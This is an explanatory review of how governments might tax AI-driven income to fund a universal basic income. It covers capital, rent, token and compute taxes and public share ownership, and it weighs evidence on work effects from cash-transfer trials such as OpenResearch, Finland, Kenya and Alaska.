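
Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes, which raise around a quarter of GDP. At the same ratio, a UBI costing 11% of GDP would add 16.5 percentage points to the rate. Such high rates encourage evasion and push people to do things for themselves. For example, the tax raises the price of using a dishwasher but not of washing up by hand. Korinek and Lockwood would respond by taxing different goods at different rates, which most tax economists now think is not worth the trouble.

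A consumption tax also misses profits that owners never spend. That matters most in the second stage, when nearly all the returns go into more data centres because a few owners have everything they want or because AI systems control the money. Governments would then have to tax the capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists usually put at around 4%. In a variant with fast-growing capital and people who care more about a steady standard of living, it rises to about 11%.

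These rates apply to the whole stock of AI capital, not to its profits. They depend on the assumption that the AI's owners keep reinvesting the same share of what is left after tax, however high the tax. Owners who could move the capital abroad would probably not keep reinvesting the same share under a heavy tax.

### Taxing capital income, rents and land

The usual objection to taxing capital income is that it discourages investment. Suppose a company will build a data centre only if it expects to keep a return of at least 8%. If the project earns 20%, economists call the first 8 points the normal return and the other 12 a rent. A 50% tax on the whole return leaves 10%, so the company still builds. But the same tax would leave only 5% on a second project that earns 10%, so the company would cancel it. A tax on the rent alone would let both projects go ahead.

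In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, any tax on the normal return is worse than a consumption tax that raises the same money. They would tax the normal return only if evasion or other practical problems limited the consumption tax. They would tax rents heavily at every stage, whether they come from land, radio spectrum, unique datasets or monopoly power.

Rents are hard to recognise. An AI company that earns 50% a year may be the only survivor of ten that investors backed, and the investors' average return across all ten may have been ordinary. One solution is for the government to let companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, then tax the cash it later produces. But the government would also have to refund part of the losses of the nine that failed, which is hard to do in practice.

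Land is the easiest asset to tax, because nobody can move it and a tax doesn't reduce the supply. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that all natural resources, including land, earn less than 5% of national income, so even a 100% tax on those earnings would fund less than half of a UBI costing 11% of GDP.

In today's economy, part of a capital tax eventually falls on workers, because the tax reduces investment and leaves them with less equipment and lower productivity. This effect matters less if machines replace workers instead of helping them. A lawyer whom AI has already displaced might even benefit if fewer data centres were built.

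Growiec and colleagues favour capital taxes more than Korinek and Lockwood do. They expect almost all income to go eventually to the owners of computing hardware and robots, so only a tax that reaches those owners could reduce inequality much. Their framework leaves out how far taxes would reduce investment, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main concern, so the two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Growiec and colleagues add that the government would have to link the UBI to capital income, or the UBI would become trivial as the economy grows. They expect the owners to lobby for slower increases.

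### Chips, robots and tokens

Several proposals would tax AI technology directly. A compute tax would apply to chips or data centres, a robot tax to robots, and a token tax to the use of AI models. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and AI companies often charge by the token.

Korinek and Lockwood treat compute and robot taxes as taxes on capital, which discourage investment, and would mostly keep them for the second stage. They support a token tax sooner, but only on consumers. Businesses would be exempt, as they effectively are under VAT, because taxing what companies use in production makes the economy less efficient. This exemption greatly narrows the tax. For example, a law firm that replaced a lawyer with AI would not pay it.

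In Growiec and colleagues' framework, production needs both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and instructions, which come from people or AI software. Copying software is nearly free, but someone has to build every chip. Once software can do all the cognitive work, hardware becomes the scarce input, and its owners receive almost all the income.

The table shows this with invented numbers and a simple equation of the same type, in which output is 1 / (0.5/hardware + 0.5/software). The example has no human workers.

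| Hardware | Software | Output | Software's share of income | Revenue from a 30% token tax | Revenue from a 30% hardware tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.3 | 17% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.9 | 2% | 0.02 | 1.15 |

When software becomes ten times more plentiful between the last two rows, token tax revenue nearly disappears, while hardware tax revenue keeps growing. A UBI that depended on the token tax would lose its funding just as people's cognitive work lost its market value.

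Growiec and colleagues accept that a token tax could work well at first. Software's share of income may rise sharply before it falls, and ownership of AI companies is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. The later fall in software's share depends on competition. If one company had the only model of its kind, it could keep charging far more than the model costs to run, and its software income would last. If it also owned the data centres, it could choose whether to report its profit as coming from the model or the chips, so a government that taxed only one of them would collect little.

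Under a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, governments would cap the production of chips and robots, auction tradable permits to build them and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". This amounts to a capital tax that funds a UBI. Companies would find it harder to evade because they would have to pay before they built anything. An energy tax has a similar practical advantage because electricity is already metered.

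### When to tax AI for reasons other than revenue

Subsidising AI could help a government redistribute income between workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* models a government that can see what people earn but not what work they are capable of. If cognitive workers earn more and pay more tax, some may prefer to work less so that they earn the same as manual workers and pay the same tax. AI makes this less attractive by reducing cognitive workers' pay advantage. The best policy in the model is therefore to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital, such as buildings and assembly lines.

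The policy reverses once cognitive workers earn less than manual workers. Manual workers then have an incentive to pass for cognitive workers, and AI strengthens that incentive by widening the pay gap. The government should now tax AI and subsidise both manual work and traditional capital. A UBI doesn't change either result.

By this test, it is too early to tax AI, because American graduates still earn far more than workers with only a high-school diploma, though graduates and cognitive workers are not exactly the same group. The model also has only two fixed types of worker. It helps explain why the right policy might change direction, but it can't be used to work out how high the tax should be.

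### Owning the shares

Under universal basic capital, the public receives profits by owning shares in companies instead of by taxing them. A government could hold the shares in a sovereign wealth fund and pay out the returns, or give each person a stake. Korinek and Lockwood recommend starting before AI has displaced many workers, partly because shares work as insurance. Dividends will be large if AI companies do extremely well, which is when displaced workers will need them most, and small if AI disappoints, in which case workers will probably still have their jobs.

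Who pays depends on how the public gets the shares. If the government buys them at market price, current taxpayers pay, or future taxpayers do if it borrows the money. If it requires companies to issue new shares to the fund, existing shareholders pay, because each of their shares is then a smaller part of the company. This is in effect a one-off tax on wealth, but investors who expect the government to repeat it will treat it like any other tax on capital.

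To pay every American adult a full UBI of $12,000 a year, a fund would need about $81 trillion, or more than two and a half times GDP. This assumes a return of 4% a year after inflation, which requires $300,000 of shares for each of 270 million adults. By comparison, 5% of a company worth $1 trillion is $185 per adult, which would pay about $7 a year. OpenAI's proposal therefore makes sense as a beginning, but it would fall far short of a basic income unless AI companies came to be worth many times what the whole economy produces today.

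Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital because the payment would rise automatically with the value of capital, and because it narrows the gap in ownership. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate the stakes, since otherwise those who needed cash would sell to those who had it, and ownership would become concentrated again. The drawback is that a displaced lawyer with $300,000 of shares could not sell them to pay off a mortgage.

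### Could AI profits fund a UBI of 11% of GDP?

Nayebi (2025) estimates in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* that AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks machines can do to fund $12,000 a year for every American adult. He puts the cost of those payments at 11% of GDP.

The calculation starts from capital's share of GDP, which is

capital share = (*γ* × *α*)^(1/*σ*) × (*A* × *κ*)^(1 − 1/*σ*)

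Here *γ* is the productivity of AI relative to earlier automation at tasks machines can do, and *α* is the proportion of tasks machines can do, 42%. The elasticity *σ*, 0.66, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. *A* is general productivity, about 1.07, and *κ* is the value of capital divided by yearly output, about 3.3. With *γ* at 1, the level of earlier automation, the capital share comes to about 14%.

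The government collects a fraction *Θ* of capital income after operating costs, which take a fraction *c*. The UBI is affordable if

*Θ* × (1 − *c*) × capital share ≥ 0.11

Nayebi sets *Θ* at 14.5%, the effective rate of US federal corporate tax, and *c* at 60%, based on estimates of OpenAI's margins and running costs. The government then collects 0.145 × 0.40, or 5.8% of capital income. Solving the two equations for *γ* gives

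*γ* = (1.90 / 0.141)^0.66 ≈ 5.6

If the government collected a third of the income after costs, the threshold would fall to about 3.2. Nayebi concludes that raising the public share from low to moderate matters more than going from there to full nationalisation.

The 1.90 in the last equation is the capital share that the UBI requires, so capital income would have to be 190% of GDP, which is impossible. Even if capital received all of GDP, Nayebi's tax would fund a payment of 5.8% of GDP, about half of the UBI. The equation can give a share above 100% because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed however high *γ* rises. The threshold of 3.2 is possible, but it still requires a capital share of 83%.

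Another problem is that *γ* does not measure productivity, so we can learn little from the 5.6 about how good AI has to become. Nayebi assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, which makes the exponent in his equation for total output negative. Raising *γ* therefore reduces the output that a given amount of capital and labour can produce. With one unit of each, half of all tasks automatable and *σ* at 0.5, doubling *γ* cuts output from 2 to 0.8.

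The affordability condition is still sound, and it doesn't depend on *γ*. The table shows, using this condition, what share of capital income the government would have to collect to fund the UBI.

| Capital's share of GDP | Collection rate needed, no operating costs | Collection rate needed, 60% operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 83% |
| 50% | 22% | 55% |
| 75% | 15% | 37% |
| 100% | 11% | 28% |

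Operating costs make a large difference, and 60% is probably too high for the economy as a whole. When OpenAI pays for computing, the money becomes income for whoever owns the data centre, and the government can tax it there. But governments already spend what they collect from capital, so the rates in the table would have to be added to existing taxes unless governments cut other spending. At today's capital share, the new tax would have to take about a third of all capital income, which would be a very large increase. If the share rose to three quarters, 15% would be enough.

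Nayebi also finds that a UBI is easier to fund if a few firms dominate AI, because they make larger profits. He assumes that *m* equal firms earn a pure profit of 1/*m* of output, so five firms earn 20%. But he applies this share to the output of the whole economy, not just the AI sector. If AI sales were a tenth of GDP, the five firms' profit would be 2% of GDP, and the government would collect about 0.1% of GDP at his central values.

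The direction of the result is more plausible than its size, but the result is a poor argument for monopoly. Customers pay for monopoly profits through higher prices, and everyone who receives the UBI is a customer. If a company overcharges the public by $100 and pays $14.50 of that in tax, the public is still $85.50 worse off after the government returns the tax to them. Nayebi accepts that his result concerns funding, not welfare, and argues that governments should plan competition policy and redistribution together. Even so, a state that relied on AI dividends would have an incentive to be lenient with the companies that paid them.

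### Why a UBI might not slow automation

A UBI could raise living standards and still leave companies automating more than is good for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain this with a model of *N* identical firms that sell to one another's workers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the full difference between the wage and the cost of AI. The worker then spends less, but the firm bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales because all the firms share them.

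Let *s* be the saving per task, ℓ the sales lost per task, and *k* a measure of how quickly automation becomes harder as a firm does more of it. Then

share of tasks each firm automates = (*s* − ℓ/*N*) / *k*

share that would maximise their combined profit = (*s* − ℓ) / *k*

The difference, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the over-automation wedge, is

wedge = ℓ × (1 − 1/*N*) / *k*

In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the firms' products. Automating a task that pays $100 saves $70 but costs the firms as a group $35 in lost sales. When there are very many firms, each ignores almost all of that $35 and automates twice as much as would be best for the group. With seven firms and *k* at $100, each automates 65% of its tasks, though their combined profit would be highest at 35%. No firm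 can fix this by automating less on its own, because it would give up savings and still lose sales when the others lay off workers.

A UBI adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't affect the decision to automate. In the seven-firm case, the share of automated tasks stays at 65%. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, since the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A UBI could make the problem slightly worse if higher sales attracted new firms, because each firm would then bear a smaller part of the damage.

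A tax on each automated task would change how much firms choose to automate. The right tax is ℓ × (1 − 1/*N*), where ℓ is the sales lost per automated task and *N* is the number of firms. This equals the part of the loss that falls on other firms. With seven firms, the tax is $30 per task and reduces automation from 65% to 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining or wage insurance. Both raise the incomes of displaced workers in particular, which reduces ℓ and therefore the loss to other firms. A UBI paid to everyone does not have this effect.

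Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that their model has one sector, one period and identical firms, and that their result on UBI applies to the version they modelled, not to every design. They add that the effect would require lay-offs on a scale that has not yet happened, and that if displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. The tax also requires officials to observe how many tasks each firm has automated. A country that introduced it alone might drive automation abroad, so they suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, as in carbon policy.

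The model's treatment of prices is a further reason for caution. In the basic version, firms always produce and sell the same quantity, so they lose revenue through lower prices. That hurts the firms but helps everyone who buys from them, and the model doesn't count this gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a similar point when they let AI raise output, because their welfare measure counts money and not what it buys. This criticism doesn't affect the argument that a UBI leaves the incentive to automate unchanged, but it makes the claim that the resulting automation harms both workers and owners much less secure.

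### Countries that lose the jobs and host no AI companies

So far, the shareholder and the three workers have lived in the same country. Suppose a firm in a country without AI companies pays bookkeepers $10 million a year, and the government collects 25% of that in wage taxes. A foreign AI company then offers to do the work for $3 million. The table shows what the government could still collect with a 20% profit tax and a 10% withholding tax, which the firm deducts from the fee before sending it abroad.

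| Revenue | Before AI | After AI, firm has local customers | After AI, firm had foreign clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tax | $2.5 million | $0 | $0 |
| Withholding tax on the AI fee | $0 | $0.3 million | $0 |
| Tax on the firm's savings | $0 | Up to $1.4 million | $0 |
| Total | $2.5 million | Up to $1.7 million | $0 |

In the last column, the foreign clients cancel their contracts and buy the AI directly, so no taxable transaction takes place in the country. Countries that export office work are therefore in the weakest position. They could still tax land and whatever their residents buy, including AI services, but residents without incomes don't buy much. The country as a whole becomes poorer, though Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within it may even fall, because the people who gain most live elsewhere.

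Higher taxes on capital are risky for a country that acts alone. Companies can move patents, contracts and profits to places with lower taxes, and Nayebi warns that governments competing for data centres may keep public revenue low even as AI profits rise sharply. Growiec and colleagues describe a way around this problem: base a company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country rather than the location of its headquarters. The company then can't avoid contributing by moving its head office to a tax haven, because its customers stay in the country.

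*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for dividing a company's tax base between countries. Each country's share would be a weighted average of its shares of AI usage, revenue, users and physical operations. A country with 10% of a company's usage, 5% of its revenue, 12% of its users and none of its data centres could tax 6.75% of the base if the weights were equal. If only data centres counted, it could tax nothing, so governments would fight over the weights. The plan also relies on a ledger that splits the value of each piece of work between people, software, robots, data and other capital. Syed and colleagues admit that the split would be approximate and that companies would try to game it. Nobody has tested the system in practice.

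Nayebi argues that the country where an AI company is based has no exclusive moral claim to the company's profits, since workers, users and writers of training data in many countries helped create them. He lists withholding taxes, royalties, treaties and internationally governed funds as ways to share the money, without choosing among them. Growiec and colleagues write that a UBI would need global administration if machines could do all work. No institution now has the power to collect that money, and the countries that host the AI companies would have to agree to give some of it away.

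A country can also own part of an AI industry that it doesn't host. Norway built its public fund from oil revenue, and Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-term returns on its reserves. A similar fund could buy shares in foreign AI companies and collect some of the profits that replaced local wages. But without income like Norway's oil revenue, a country that relied on exporting bookkeeping services would have to buy the shares while its tax revenue was falling.

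## What cash trials found, and how far they apply to displaced professionals

The tax increase needed to fund a UBI depends partly on whether people would work less. Researchers have tested this by giving people regular cash and comparing them with similar people who got little or none. Recipients in rich countries mostly worked slightly less or about as much as before, while those in poor countries often worked more. None of these trials paid enough to replace a professional salary, and few of the participants earned one.

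### The main trials

Most of the trials tested a guaranteed income rather than a UBI, because they selected people on low or modest incomes. The trial in Kenya is closer to a UBI, since every adult in the chosen villages was eligible. Alaska's dividend is a permanent policy, not a trial, but it is the longest-running cash payment to a whole population.

| Place and dates | Payment | Recipients and comparison group | Effect on work and earnings | Effect on well-being |
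|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois (OpenResearch), 2020–2023 | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes; 2,000 similar people on $50 a month | Employment down 4.1 percentage points, hours down 1.3 a week, own income down $1,800 a year | Higher in the first year only |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | €1,200 a month for three years | 107 people aged 21–40 living alone on modest incomes; 1,580 similar people | No significant change in employment or hours | Better mental health and life satisfaction |
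| Finland, 2017–2018 | €560 a month for two years, in place of a basic unemployment benefit | 2,000 unemployed people; other people on the same benefits | Days in work unchanged in the first year, about six more in the second | 8–11% less use of psychotropic drugs |
| Kenya, from 2018 | About $22.50 a month per adult, for two or 12 years | All adults in 124 villages; 100 villages with no payment | No fall in total work after about two years, but a move from wage work to self-employment | Slightly less hunger, illness and depression |
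| United States and Canada, 1968 to about 1980 | Negative income tax, usually for three years or more | Several thousand low-income families; similar families without it | Less work, by amounts still in dispute | Happier couples in Manitoba |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | Nearly all residents; a weighted mix of other states | Employment unchanged, part-time work up 1.8 points | Not part of the employment study |

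### The OpenResearch trial

The most informative of these trials for the United States was run by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) reports its results for work. Participants' household income averaged $29,900, so the payment raised it by about 40%. Roughly 58% had a job at the start, and a fifth had a bachelor's degree.

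All 3,000 participants first received $50 a month for some months and answered surveys. A lottery then raised the payment to $1,000 a month for a third of them. Because the others kept getting $50, few people in either group dropped out, and 96% took part in the final survey. Low dropout matters because a trial that loses half its participants may end up comparing two quite different sets of people.

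The estimated fall in employment depends on the data source. In surveys, recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group. In the records that employers send to the unemployment insurance system, they were 6.6 points less likely. Vivalt and colleagues prefer a combined estimate of 4.1 points. The employers' records miss gig and contract work, but the surveys show no sign that recipients moved into such work.

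Recipients earned about 16 cents less for each extra dollar they received. Their partners also worked less, and the household earned about 28 cents less in total, which left it about 72 cents better off. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, training or looking for work.

Recipients in the trial by Vivalt and colleagues stayed out of work longer between jobs, by 0.8 months on top of an average of 7.8, and applied for fewer positions. The jobs they found were no better in pay, benefits, hours, stability or treatment at work, and the trial could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. These results don't support the expectation, common among supporters of a basic income, that it would let people hold out for a better job. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were not significantly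 more likely to start one. The trial also had no significant effect on degrees.

In the first year, recipients were happier, less stressed and in better mental health than the comparison group, but these differences then disappeared. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found little change in who made decisions or did the chores at home.

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues reported that the gap in employment narrowed after the payments stopped and was no longer statistically significant. In *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues plan a follow-up covering November 2023 to March 2026, which should give a fuller answer. Whether financial gains last in other American schemes is also "largely unanswered", according to the UBI piloters network (2026).

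### A short break or a lost job

Supporters and critics of a basic income both cite the OpenResearch results. UBI Works' *Sam Altman's Basic Income Study* calls the effect on work small, "equal to an extra 15 minute break a day". The arithmetic is right, since the average reduction of 1.3 hours a week is about 16 minutes per working day. But that average comes mainly from a minority who had no job. If 4.1 in every 100 people give up a 40-hour week, average hours fall by 1.6, which is more than the whole reduction. The usual effect was therefore no change in hours, though a few people spent much longer out of work.

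UBI Works also attributes most of the fall to single parents, who may have good reasons to work less. But the time diaries in the September 2025 version show larger falls among people without children at home.

Critics put more weight on the direction of the effect than on its size. *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, states their case in its title. The OpenResearch results support part of it. The fall in work grew during the trial and did not lead to better jobs or more education. The first version of the OpenResearch paper, in 2024, put the fall in employment at 2.0 percentage points, and revisions have since moved closer to the critics' view. The claim of dependence is harder to defend, because it suggests that people lose the ability or the will to support themselves. In that case, the gap in work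 between recipients and the control group should have persisted after the payments stopped. It seems to have shrunk, though the estimate is imprecise.

A better defence of the payment is that it let people take more time off, which they valued. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that each dollar the programme cost the government, after counting lost tax revenue, was worth about a dollar to recipients. On that view the payment works as intended, and whether it is worth the money depends on how much society cares about the people who get it. Anyone who defends the payment this way has to give up the claim that cash pays for itself by making people more productive.

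### Small trials and noisy results

Many American cities have run pilots, and supporters often say that these show no effect on work, or even a rise. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), another American Enterprise Institute publication, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. Thirty of them chose recipients at random and published employment results. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest pilots they lowered it by 3.2 points.

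The average of 0.8 gives a pilot with 100 recipients as much weight as the one in Los Angeles, which had 3,202. Half of the pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. In a pilot with 151 recipients and a comparison group of 175, with about half of the participants in work, chance alone can shift the measured effect by about 11 points either way. The estimates ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20, about the range to expect from small samples even if the true effect were the same everywhere. The large pilots deserve more weight, although the one in Los Angeles lost 55% of its participants before the end.

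The German trial has the same weakness. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients neither left the labour market nor cut their hours significantly. They felt better, and gave almost 8% of the money to charity, relatives or friends. The payment was large relative to participants' net incomes, which were between €1,100 and €2,600 a month according to the Frankfurt School, one of the institutions involved.

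The German trial's results rest on 107 recipients, WU Vienna reports. If people's weekly hours typically differ from the average by about 10, a comparison of this size has a margin of error of about two hours, or somewhat less if it uses participants' earlier answers. The trial could easily have missed a fall of 1.3 hours, as found in Texas and Illinois. The German researchers also chose only people who lived alone, so they could not measure cuts in a partner's hours, which made up about half of the total fall in household hours in the American trial.

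### What happens to other benefits

Cash can affect work in two ways. It makes people richer, so they can afford more time off, and the program's rules can change how much they gain from an extra hour of work. Leaving out other taxes, someone who earns $15 for an extra hour keeps all of it under a UBI. They keep $7.50 under a negative income tax whose payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, and nothing under a welfare benefit that falls by a full dollar.

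A negative income tax can lead a factory worker who had no benefits before to work less, and a single mother who was on welfare to work more. This is roughly what happened in the trials of the 1970s. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2024) found that people who had been on welfare worked more under the negative income tax in Denver and Manitoba.

Couples worked less, but for decades economists thought the effect was small. A 1985 review by Philip Robins estimated the reduction at about two weeks of full-time work a year for husbands and three for wives. Chris Riddell and W. Craig Riddell have since reanalysed the data for two-parent families and found much larger reductions in New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba. They also found that in Gary and Seattle, the families who got the payment were different from the comparison families at the start, which makes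 the results from those two cities unreliable.

*Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) describes the earlier analysts' mistakes. In New Jersey, they left out about half of the 1,357 families, including couples who separated or missed interviews, and ignored the first and last six months. In Manitoba, the government closed the project without paying for any analysis. The Riddells went to the archives in Winnipeg and entered the missing paper records by hand, which enlarged the sample to 821 couples.

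The new records also contain good news for supporters. Couples in Manitoba were happier with their marriages, did more housework and socialized more. The Riddells reject the finding that a guaranteed income broke up marriages in Seattle and Denver, which had done much to turn Congress against the idea. The result came entirely from Seattle. *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) argues that researchers at the time concentrated on hours of work and gave too little attention to whether poor people's lives improved.

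Finland replaced a basic unemployment benefit with a payment of the same size that people could keep if they found a job, which strengthened the incentive to work but left most recipients' incomes unchanged. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that this cut the share of full-time pay lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points, or €460 a month on a job paying €2,000. Even so, recipients worked no more days in the first year than other unemployed people. They worked about six more days in the second year, but the government had by then tightened the rules for everyone else, which makes that result harder to interpret.

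The Finnish trial also removed the duty to look for work, and employment did not fall. VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment*, from the institute where two of the researchers worked, states that no realistic national policy could improve incentives as much as the trial did. So for people who have been out of work for some time, keeping more of their pay may not be enough to get them into work. They may lack the health, the skills or a willing employer.

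Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho (2025), in *Health effects of cash transfers*, used prescription records and found the drop in psychotropic drug use shown in the table. They think extra income explains the drop, because most participants kept claiming unemployment benefits and so made little use of the freedom from conditions. Prescription records are better evidence than the trial's well-being survey, which fewer than a third of recipients answered.

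### Poor places and whole communities

In poor countries, lack of money can stop people from working. A farmer in Kenya may know how to run a shop but lack the money to stock it. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, summarises a review of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The review found that recipients worked more on average, and that they also earned more, ate better and felt better.

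*Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020) compared cash from the charity GiveDirectly with a job-training scheme in Rwanda. Neither clearly raised the share of young people in work, though a mid-sized grant increased productive time by 6.5 hours a week.

GiveDirectly also pays for the trial in Kenya, which Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues are evaluating. Some villages were promised the monthly payment for 12 years and others for two. After about two years, adults in both groups had received the same amount, but those with the 12-year promise had started more businesses. Many of them had pooled their payments in savings clubs, whose members take turns collecting the whole pot. The guarantee of future money therefore changed how people used the money they already had, an effect that three-year trials in rich countries can't capture.

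The Kenyan trial can also show what happens when a whole community gets cash. Recipients buy from their neighbours, so demand for local work rises. An earlier GiveDirectly programme in Kenya, which Dennis Egger and colleagues studied, raised local economic activity by about $2.50 for every dollar paid out. That is partly because the money came from abroad. When a country taxes some residents to pay others, the taxed residents buy less.

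Community effects can also reduce work. In the 1970s, every low-income family in the small town of Dauphin, Manitoba, could claim the negative income tax. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner (2017) found that the share of people in the labour market fell by about 11 percentage points. They attribute roughly 30% of the fall to living in a town where everyone could claim, which may have made it more acceptable not to work. A trial that pays scattered individuals, like the one in Texas and Illinois, would not measure this effect.

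### Alaska

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend funded by oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) estimated its effect on work by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of states whose labour markets had followed a similar path before 1982. After the dividend began, employment in Alaska was about the same as in the mix, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, but that spending from the dividend created enough local jobs to make up for it.

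Other researchers have found that Alaskans work less. Corinth and Mayhew cite estimates by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn in which a 10% rise in income reduces work by 1.5% for men and 1.8% for married women. For a single man with an income of $50,000, a $1,606 dividend raises income by about 3%, so he would work about 0.5% less. A comparison between states could hardly detect so small a change, so the two results can be reconciled.

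Alaska's annual dividend is the best evidence that a permanent, universal payment does not by itself make people stop working. But the dividend is only about 13% of a $12,000 UBI, and Alaska does not tax earnings to fund it.

### From low pay to professional pay

The people in these trials were very different from the lawyer in the running example. Most were poor or on modest pay, and the cash came on top of what they already had. A UBI of $12,000 would add about 11% to the lawyer's reduced pay, compared with 40% for the average household in the OpenResearch trial.

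The German researchers left out high earners because an extra €1,200 a month would be less likely to change their behaviour, the study's leader, Jürgen Schupp, explained in an interview in UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth*. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The OpenResearch trial did include graduates, about 200 of whom would have received the payment. For a group that small, the margin of error for employment is about eight percentage points, twice the effect in the whole sample.

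Lottery winners provide better evidence on higher earners because they come from all income groups and, among people who play, chance decides who wins. The table shows how much less people earned for each extra dollar of unearned income, and what the same response would mean for a lawyer who still earns $110,000 and receives an extra $12,000 a year.

| Evidence | Fall in earnings per extra dollar | Fall in the lawyer's yearly earnings |
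|---|---|---|
| Swedish lottery winners | 4 to 17 cents over a lifetime, less for older winners | $500–$2,000 |
| Massachusetts lottery winners | About 11 cents | $1,300 |
| OpenResearch trial | 16 cents | $1,900 |
| American lottery winners, national tax records | 52 cents | $6,200 |

The Swedish figures come from David Cesarini and colleagues (2017), the Massachusetts one from Guido Imbens and colleagues (2001), and the last from Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024). The figures differ partly because each study converts a prize into a yearly income differently. Cesarini and colleagues found that winners responded similarly whatever their education. Golosov and colleagues found that better-off households cut their earnings by more per dollar than poorer ones, the opposite of what Schupp expected.

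Even the largest of these responses is less than 6% of the lawyer's pay, so there is little support for fears that a UBI of this size would make professionals stop working. However, lottery winners don't pay a new tax to fund their prize. Under a UBI funded by a 19.4% tax on earnings, as in the earlier example, the lawyer is a net payer and becomes poorer. Being poorer is a reason to work more, but the lawyer also keeps less of each hour's pay, which is a reason to work less. No trial has measured the combined effect, because none has taxed its participants. In Daruich and Fernández's model, the tax accounts for much of the fall in work.

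### Artists in Ireland

Ireland has tested payments to skilled people who earn little from their skills. In 2022 its government began paying 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week, or €16,900 a year, for three years. It chose them by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants, and another 1,000 applicants served as a comparison group.

The official evaluation, published in 2025, found that recipients' income from the arts rose by more than €500 a month and their income from other work fell by about €280. They also claimed about €100 a month less in benefits, spent more time on their art and felt less anxious. The evaluators estimated that each euro of public money returned €1.39 to society, but most of that is the value they placed on better well-being.

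Of all the trials, this one comes closest to the case of the displaced translator. It suggests that cash can help people keep using a skill that the market undervalues, whereas OpenResearch's recipients mostly took more leisure. But people become artists knowing that the work pays badly, and they stay because they like it. A lawyer who used to earn $180,000 reviewing contracts is unlikely to review them for nothing. The artists could also sell their work, and their income from art rose. If AI can do the translator's work for almost nothing, the translator's extra hours may bring in very little.

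### What follows a lay-off

Unlike trial participants, who received a windfall, displaced professionals start with a loss of earnings. Decades of research show that such losses are large and long-lasting. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) found that Pennsylvanians who lost long-held jobs when their firms cut staff still earned about 25% less five or six years later than similar workers who had kept their jobs.

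Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) added up such losses over 20 years for American men with at least three years at the same employer. A mass lay-off cost them the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. If the lower figure applied to someone on $180,000, the loss would be about $250,000, compared with OpenResearch payments totalling $36,000 per recipient.

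Changes in technology seem to cause much of the loss in earnings after a lay-off. J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska (2023) used job adverts to measure how fast the skills required in each American occupation were changing, and they estimate that technological change explains 45% of the loss. Workers who lack the new skills move to occupations that still use their old ones but pay less. Many expect AI to affect professionals in a similar way, though the data come from a period when the new skill was usually working with computers.

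These studies describe the problems a basic income would have to address, but not how people would use the money. A laid-off lawyer with $1,000 a month might take longer to find a suitable job, retrain, or live on it while looking for work that AI now does. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients searched for longer but did not find better jobs. Professionals might gain more from waiting, because their jobs differ more in pay and required skills, but they might also lose more if employers see a long gap on a CV as a bad sign.

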